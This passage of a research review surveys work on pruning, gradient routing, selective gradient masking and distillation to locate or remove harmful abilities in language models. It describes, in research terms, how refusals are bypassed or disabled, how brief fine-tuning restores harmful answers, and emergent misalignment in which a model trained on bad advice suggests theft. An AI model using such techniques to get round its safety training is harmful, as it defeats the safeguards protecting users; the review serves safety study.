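Llama mostly stopped answering, while the Qwen models apologized and then answered anyway. Standard benchmarks would hardly show this because they contain few such questions. A retain set that resembles the topics the model refuses might reduce the damage, if the two kinds of answer use different weights.

The pruned models also gave harmful answers again after the researchers briefly trained them on a small set of harmful examples, and the classifier's scores largely recovered. A few examples can't teach a model much about many kinds of harm, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived the pruning. But the recovery was incomplete. A second model rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to someone with bad intentions. Unpruned models with the same training had a median score of 9, while pruned models more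 often gave answers that had the right format but no useful content.

### The effect of safety training

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training makes the ability to give harmful answers easier to separate from a model's other abilities. For each model, they measured the most that pruning could reduce harmfulness without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 5 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was 47.5 percent before the developers' instruction and safety training and 92.2 percent after it.

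The developers of OLMo 3 published checkpoints from throughout its training, which makes it possible to follow the change.

| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Reduction with one way around refusals | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.1% | Not tested |
| After training on long texts | 70.4% | Not tested |
| After training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
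| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The last column is more informative. With refusals active, part of each reduction comes from pruned models refusing more, and the later checkpoints start from lower scores, so the same absolute drop is a larger percentage. With refusals disabled, the three checkpoints start from similar scores, between 0.60 and 0.64, so the increase from 38.5 to 83.1 percent seems to reflect a real change in how easily pruning separates the two abilities. In the same test, the reduction was only 12.2 percent for a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training.

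The Qwen models fit the argument less well. With one method of bypassing refusals, the reduction was already 93.5 percent in the 14-billion-weight base model, compared with 96.3 percent after instruction and safety training. Orgad and colleagues point out that the base models sometimes refuse, and suggest that the models' original training data already contained refusals. Separation also varied with model size, from none in the smallest Qwen model tested (1.5 billion weights) to the most in the two largest.

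None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training, as the researchers acknowledge, because later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind. A direct test would train two copies of a model for equally long on preferred and rejected answers, and include harmful requests in the data for only one.

### Deleting weights before a behaviour appears

Training a model on narrowly bad advice can make it behave badly in general. A model that learns to give dangerous medical advice, for example, may later suggest theft to someone who asks about a difficult marriage. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent it with the same score:

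1. They trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples of bad advice in one domain.
2. They had the copy answer 1,000 further questions from that domain.
3. They computed the signed scores on those answers, but in the original model, and deleted the selected weights there.
4. They trained the pruned original on the same 5,000 examples.

The experiments covered medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. In every case, the pruned model gave fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions than an unpruned model with the same training, but it learned to give bad advice in the original domain about as strongly. Masks from one domain often worked when the training came from another, while pruning random weights of matching magnitude had no effect. Pruning also impaired some other abilities. For instance, Qwen 14B became significantly worse at programming with the mask from extreme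 sports.

Unlike in the other uses of a score, the researchers delete the weights before the behaviour exists. The mask is better described as containing weights the model would otherwise use to generalize from bad advice in one domain to bad behaviour elsewhere, because the model has no stored misalignment to locate yet. These mostly aren't the weights behind harmful compliance, since masks for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less.

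### Ten datasets and ten masks

A developer who wants to protect a model's refusals might freeze the weights they depend on before further training. This works only if the developer would find the same weights using different examples. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten datasets of harmful requests. For each method of selecting important weights, they counted the weights selected for all ten datasets and divided by the number selected for at least one. They then repeated the calculation without the weights that the same method selected for harmless requests.

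| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten masks | Overlap without weights for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a small trainable add-on | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

A fifth method, SafeLayer, selects a set of consecutive layers. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published results, and the last layer in the set changed when they used a different dataset. They conclude that current methods don't identify a stable set of weights for safety, and that such a set may not exist.

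To judge these numbers, we need to know what chance would produce. If each mask contains a random share q of the weights, a weight is in all ten with probability q¹⁰ and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. The expected overlap is approximately

q¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰).

The SNIP and Wanda masks contained between 1 and 9 percent of each weight matrix. The overlap expected by chance is about 10⁻¹⁹ for 1 percent masks and 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for 9 percent masks. In a model with seven billion weights, ten random 9 percent masks would share less than one weight on average. The measured overlaps are therefore far above chance, so the scores clearly depend on something that the datasets share.

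The measure is also strict, because a weight counts as shared only if it is selected for every dataset, but counts toward the total if it is selected for any. Suppose that each of ten masks contains 100 weights, of which 80 are in every mask and 20 are in no other. The overlap of all ten is 80/(80 + 200), or 0.29, even though any two of them share 80% of their weights and have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67.

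SNIP's overlap for the top 1 percent of weights in Llama 2 7B was 0.29. If the ten masks are the same size, the weights common to all of them make up between 31 and 80 percent of each mask. The share is 80 percent only if no other weight appears in more than one mask. "Low to moderate overlap" could therefore describe masks that are mostly stable or mostly unstable.

Excluding the weights that matter for harmless requests can lower the overlap without making the rest of the mask less stable. If 40 of the 80 common weights also matter for harmless requests, removing them from every mask leaves an overlap of 40/(40 + 200), or 0.17. The fall in the last column of the table therefore shows mainly that the most stable weights tend to be important in general. The fall still matters to a developer, because the remaining weights are the ones that are supposed to be specific to safety.

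The choice of datasets also affects the result. Nine of the ten came from one source. When Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron in a Llama 3 model, the overlap seemed to stabilize, and the last of the nine lowered it by only 3.3 percent. When they instead added the dataset from the other source last, the overlap dropped by 23.7 percent. With SNIP and Wanda, masks for single categories of harm also tended to overlap more when the requests were closer in meaning.

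### How both results can hold

Orgad and colleagues found a small mask that works across kinds of harm, and Li and colleagues found masks that change with the data. These results are compatible partly because they mostly concern different behaviours. Li and colleagues derived their SNIP and Wanda masks from refusals of harmful requests, while Orgad and colleagues scored harmful answers. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, the masks for producing harmful answers, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it barely overlapped, with every pair below 0.033, so the weights for harmful answers need not vary with the data even if refusal weights do.

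The usual SNIP score ignores the sign, so its masks mix weights that support a refusal with weights that oppose it. Averaging signed scores should favour weights that act consistently across examples, but nobody has tested how much this improves stability.

Even if the two studies had scored the same behaviour in the same way, their masks could differ and both still work. Suppose a harmful output equals w₁ × w₂, and both weights are 1. Deleting either weight reduces the output to 0, so the two have the same score, and a tiny difference between datasets decides which ranks first. Two masks of one weight each could therefore have no overlap, and each would still stop the behaviour completely. This is the reverse of the backup components described earlier.

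The overlap study also used larger masks. Its smallest contained 1 percent of the weights, at least a thousand times the share that Orgad and colleagues deleted. SNIP's overlap in Llama 2 7B fell from 0.42 to 0.29 as the masks shrank from 9 to 1 percent. If that trend continues, much smaller masks would overlap even less, although the weights with the very highest scores might be unusually consistent.

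Whether instability matters depends on the intervention. One working mask is enough to delete a behaviour, but a developer who freezes weights to protect refusals has to freeze every weight that later training could use to undo them, and a mask from one dataset may miss many of those weights. Researchers could settle much of the remaining disagreement by computing signed masks for harmful answers on all ten datasets, then measuring how much the masks overlap and how well each one works on the other datasets' requests.

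*NeST* (2026), which selects safety neurons with probes, reports much greater stability. When only the random seed for training the probes changed, the selections overlapped by 76.8 percent on average. Across different sets of harmful requests, the overlap exceeded 90 percent for most models, but the harmless requests stayed the same, so half of the data for each selection didn't change. These figures may also differ less from those of Li and colleagues than they seem to. If 76.8 percent is the overlap between pairs of masks, and each mask consists of a common core plus weights found in no other mask, ten such masks would have a joint overlap of only 0.40.

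### Other ways of selecting weights for safety

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) deletes far more weights. It computes each weight's Wanda score on the model's unsafe answers and on its safe ones, leaving out the words of the request, and divides the first score by the second. The weight's own magnitude cancels, so any weight whose input is three times as large during unsafe answers gets a ratio of about 3. The method then repeatedly deletes 10 percent of the weights in the matrix with the highest scores, until about 3 percent of the model's weights are gone.

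In Mistral 7B, this reduced unsafe answers from 22.8 to 1.17 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7 to 46.0 percent, and a rating of general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Deleting 3 percent of the model, spread evenly and in one pass, left 11.2 percent of answers unsafe and lowered the rating to 2.70. As with pruning before training, it mattered a great deal how the deletions were spread across the network.

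The main experiments don't compare against pruning random weights in the same matrices, so it's unclear how much the choice of individual weights contributed. After pruning, the model also refused 93.2 percent of a set of harmful requests, up from 55.7 percent. Without a test that disables refusals, we can't tell whether pruning removed the ability to write unsafe answers or mainly made the model refuse more. This is weaker evidence for localization than Orgad and colleagues provide, even though the reduction in unsafe answers looks just as impressive.

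Qi and colleagues chose which weights to train using a score that multiplies a gradient by a standard deviation. They trained 1 percent of the weights in a base version of Llama 3 8B on safe answers for 100 steps. Attack success fell from 41.2 to 7.4 percent when they trained the highest-scoring weights, and to 34.8 percent when they trained random ones. They also trained models that already had safety training on ordinary tasks, changing only the 10 percent of weights with the lowest scores. After an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was trained this way to classify news, attack success was 15.8 percent, compared with 15.0 before training and 25.4 after training a random 10 percent. Accuracy on the news task was about the same in both cases, so training the lowest-scoring weights didn't preserve safety just because the model learned less.

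These are large advantages over random weights, whereas random masks did as well as chosen ones in several unlearning experiments. One likely reason is that training lasted only 100 steps. Weights with large gradients change the loss fastest, so their early advantage might disappear with longer training. The random weights also came from the whole model, while the highest scores clustered in the middle layers and in the matrices that determine what attention heads pass on. Some of the advantage may therefore come from choosing the right parts of the network rather than the right weights within them.

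*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) controls for layer choice by drawing its random neurons from the same layers as the chosen ones. Training the chosen neurons still improved safety more than training the random ones. Switching off the chosen neurons harmed safety far more than switching off the random ones, and affected general abilities about as little. In these models at least, the choice of layers doesn't explain the whole benefit.

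If a model's refusals depend on a few neurons, disabling those neurons can stop it from refusing. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a training method that aims to remove this dependence. The method fits a simple classifier in each layer to tell harmful from harmless requests, and selects the neurons on which the classifier relies most. It suppresses those neurons while training continues, which forces the model to use others, and then repeats the selection. High scores for a few safety neurons may therefore reflect how developers trained a particular model, and further training can change those scores.

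## Training models so that an ability sits in known weights

Developers can choose which weights will hold an ability before they train a model, instead of scoring the weights afterward to find them. For example, they can reserve some weights for knowledge of virology, arrange for virology texts to change mainly those weights during training, and delete the reserved weights at the end.

### Gradient routing

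In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example, where 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. The whole network still helps to predict each example, but the example changes only some of the weights.

The test used a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total.

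1. **Expand:** they added new neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route:** they trained the model from scratch on all the stories. On selected words in the forget stories, the original neurons in those layers learned more slowly, not at all, or in reverse, while the new neurons learned normally.
3. **Ablate:** they deleted the new neurons, then trained the model very briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

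The natural comparison is filtering, or training a model without the forget set. Filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining when every forget story had a label. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering, even after retraining on 64 forget stories. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion wasn't specific to biology. The loss was raised more on biology than on web text only after they had repaired the model on web text and then retrained it on two biology texts. The biology loss was then 0.18 above its original value, and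 the web loss was 0.03 above.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Each article got one of three treatments.

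| Article | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights the article changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the others | Off | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining 90% | On | All weights |

The treatment in the second row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero permanently.

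Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient during backpropagation, which also changed the gradients of earlier layers and still let forget examples update some ordinary weights. SGTM computes the whole gradient and then sets the entries for the ordinary weights to zero. On Wikipedia, the older method impaired learning so much that its final losses resembled those of a model trained on filtered data a fifth of the way through training.

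### Examples without labels

An unlabelled biology article can change every weight, so some biology knowledge should end up in the ordinary ones. Suppose a model's output on a biology question is a + b, where a is a reserved weight and b an ordinary one. Both start at 0, and the correct output is 1. Labelled questions change only a, while unlabelled questions change both weights equally. If one question in five lacks a label, a moves five times as far as b, and learning stops at a = 5/6 and b = 1/6. Deleting a then leaves an output of only 1/6. If we had instead filtered out the labelled questions and trained a model without a, the unlabelled ones would eventually have raised b to 1.

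Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved weights predict a topic well, unlabelled examples of it produce little error, so they barely change the ordinary weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of an ability leaks outside its reserved weights, using a model with 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled during training, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. The model still predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was equivalent to 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. The leak stayed at or below 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. However, the missing labels were random, while a real classifier tends to miss particular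 kinds of text, and the labelled examples may not teach the reserved weights to handle those.

The evidence for how absorption works is weaker than the evidence that leaks are small. In Shilov and colleagues' model, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But it changed the ordinary weights nearly as much as English did, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why so little leaked. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes its evidence for absorption as weak.

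### Removal, relearning and cost

To compare methods, Shilov and colleagues worked out how much of the normal training compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of article as well as each method's model did.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Filtering out biology | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filtering out biology and related topics | 4% | 33% | 115% |

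The filtered models exceed 100 percent on general knowledge because they trained on other articles with the compute that biology would have used. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related topics than the broader filter did, but it slowed general learning by 5 or 6 percent.

The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did. This took 92 million biology tokens after either SGTM or the broader filter, and 85 million after the narrower filter, but only 13 million after RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on forget examples towards a random direction.

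However, the SGTM model was poor at biology even before the deletion, at a level an ordinary model reaches with 15 percent of its training compute. It would therefore serve trusted researchers poorly if a developer gave them the full model and everyone else the reduced one. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology articles also change some shared weights, the figure rose to 70 percent before deletion and 12 percent after it.

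### Several abilities and larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Texts on a subject always updated that subject's module and updated the shared weights half the time. With 800 million weights and complete labels, the model closely matched models trained on filtered data. A single training run produced all five combinations of subjects they tested, whereas filtering would have needed a separate run for each.

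They also trained models with only half of the data labelled. With its module off, the modular model predicted a removed subject as well as an ordinary model does 60 percent of the way through training. The filtered model matched an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through. Much of what helps to predict a specialist text is ordinary language, so the 60 percent figure does not necessarily mean that the removal failed. In a smaller test on children's stories, a model that had never seen one of the topics still reached 65 percent on it.

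A simpler design did about as well with complete labels. Roland and colleagues trained the main model without the four subjects, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA on each subject. But this design did no better than filtering when half of the labels were missing, and it usually got worse when several LoRAs were active at once.

The results held across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and larger models fell further behind on the subjects they were meant to lack. Roland and colleagues did only one run at each size from 2 billion weights up, and the 5-billion-weight model did unexpectedly well on virology when it was meant to retain that subject, which they attribute to their settings. Their retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject. Ward and colleagues have applied routing to models with 8 and 32 billion weights, but only in small sets of weights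 added to finished, frozen models. These results don't establish that routing would work throughout the training of a frontier model, or that the separation would survive later instruction and safety training.

### Separation and ordinary unlearning

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used SGTM to test a common belief about entanglement, the degree to which two abilities share structure inside a network. The belief is that removing biology does more damage if it shares a lot of structure with other knowledge. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method, but this one varied the model.

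They trained six models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps. They didn't delete the reserved weights. By three measures, the final layer's activations for biology moved further from those for other topics as the share of SGTM rose, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent.

They then applied three unlearning methods, none of which was given the locations of the reserved weights. The table compares how much each method had damaged retained knowledge once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

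| Unlearning method | What it does | Damage in the ordinary model compared with the most separated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology, mainly on words the model predicts confidently | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | Pushes activations on biology towards a random direction | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times as much |

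The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence regularization, the error ranges overlap. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20 percent SGTM did about as well as the most separated ones.

Because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, the cause must lie in the models. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. SGTM concentrates biology in a few weights, so it changed where the knowledge sits as well as how separate it is, although knowing the location didn't help unlearning in the planted-knowledge test described earlier. SGTM also made Shilov and colleagues' model worse at biology before any deletion. If the same happened here, the most separated models knew less biology to begin with, and a rise of 0.4 in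 the loss may not mean that each model lost the same amount of knowledge. SGTM also trains most of the network to work while some weights are off, which might make it more resistant to damage in general. Repeating the experiment with a random set of articles in place of biology would help test this.

### How the training text presents a fact

Developers may be able to make unlearning easier without reserving any weights. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models with two to seven billion weights on facts about invented people. They varied only the wording and arrangement of the text.

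Facts that appeared in three different wordings were harder to remove than facts that appeared in one. Rewording only the facts to be kept made unlearning easier, and so did rewording all the facts. Repetition may explain part of this, since a fact with three wordings also appears more often.

The arrangement of the facts had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues used a score on which 0.5 means a method removes the facts to be kept as fast as the target facts. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each training example contained one fact. When a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, most scores fell to about 0.5, so the unlearning was almost useless. Giving each fact its own sentence helped, as did removing all the facts in a passage together.

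These results fit the idea that entanglement makes unlearning harder, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how the models represented the facts. They also studied only fine-tuning, so the effect might differ for facts learned in the original training.

### Distilling into fresh weights

Another approach works on a model that has already learned the unwanted ability, even if nobody knows where that ability is. After unlearning suppresses the ability, a second model, called the student, is trained to imitate the unlearned model. This is distillation, but the student can be as large as the original. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a student with fresh weights can learn what the unlearned model still does without inheriting the knowledge that model only suppresses.

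Their most informative experiment started with two models of 100 million weights, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two models' outputs were nearly identical, even on Korean text. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

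Lee and colleagues then used the bilingual model, after ordinary unlearning, as the teacher in place of the English-only model. Distilling it into a fresh student slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods tested, and in some cases the student was nearly as resistant to relearning as a filtered model. Distillation also passes the teacher's faults to the student. In an arithmetic test that aimed to remove multiplication and division, RMU had left the teacher with only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distillation helped less than it did with a better teacher.

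To save compute, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights. Each weight w becomes

(1 − α)w + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6, a weight of 2 becomes 0.8 plus some noise. Distillation then repairs the model. At its strongest, this matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

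The results were weaker on Gemma 2, an existing model with two billion weights. The model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but it lost about 5 percent on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015 percent of the amount used in the model's original training.

### Choosing before or after training

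A developer who uses routing has to name the target before training starts. This is reasonable for virology or cyberattacks, which developers already know they may want to restrict, but it doesn't work for most privacy requests. As Wu and colleagues point out, celebrities may differ on whether they want a model to forget family details from a Wikipedia page, and nobody can know their preferences in advance.

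With distillation, developers can make the choice later, but it takes far more extra compute than SGTM's 5 or 6 percent. The 60 to 80 percent comes on top of the compute already spent on the original model. The extra compute is much smaller for a company that was going to distill its model anyway to make it cheaper to run.

Routing works better than filtering when some labels are missing, but it still needs enough correct labels for the model to learn the topic in the reserved weights. It also can't cleanly separate abilities that rely on the same knowledge, such as making vaccines and making biological weapons. Filtered models are vulnerable to users who put the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own models to be vulnerable too.
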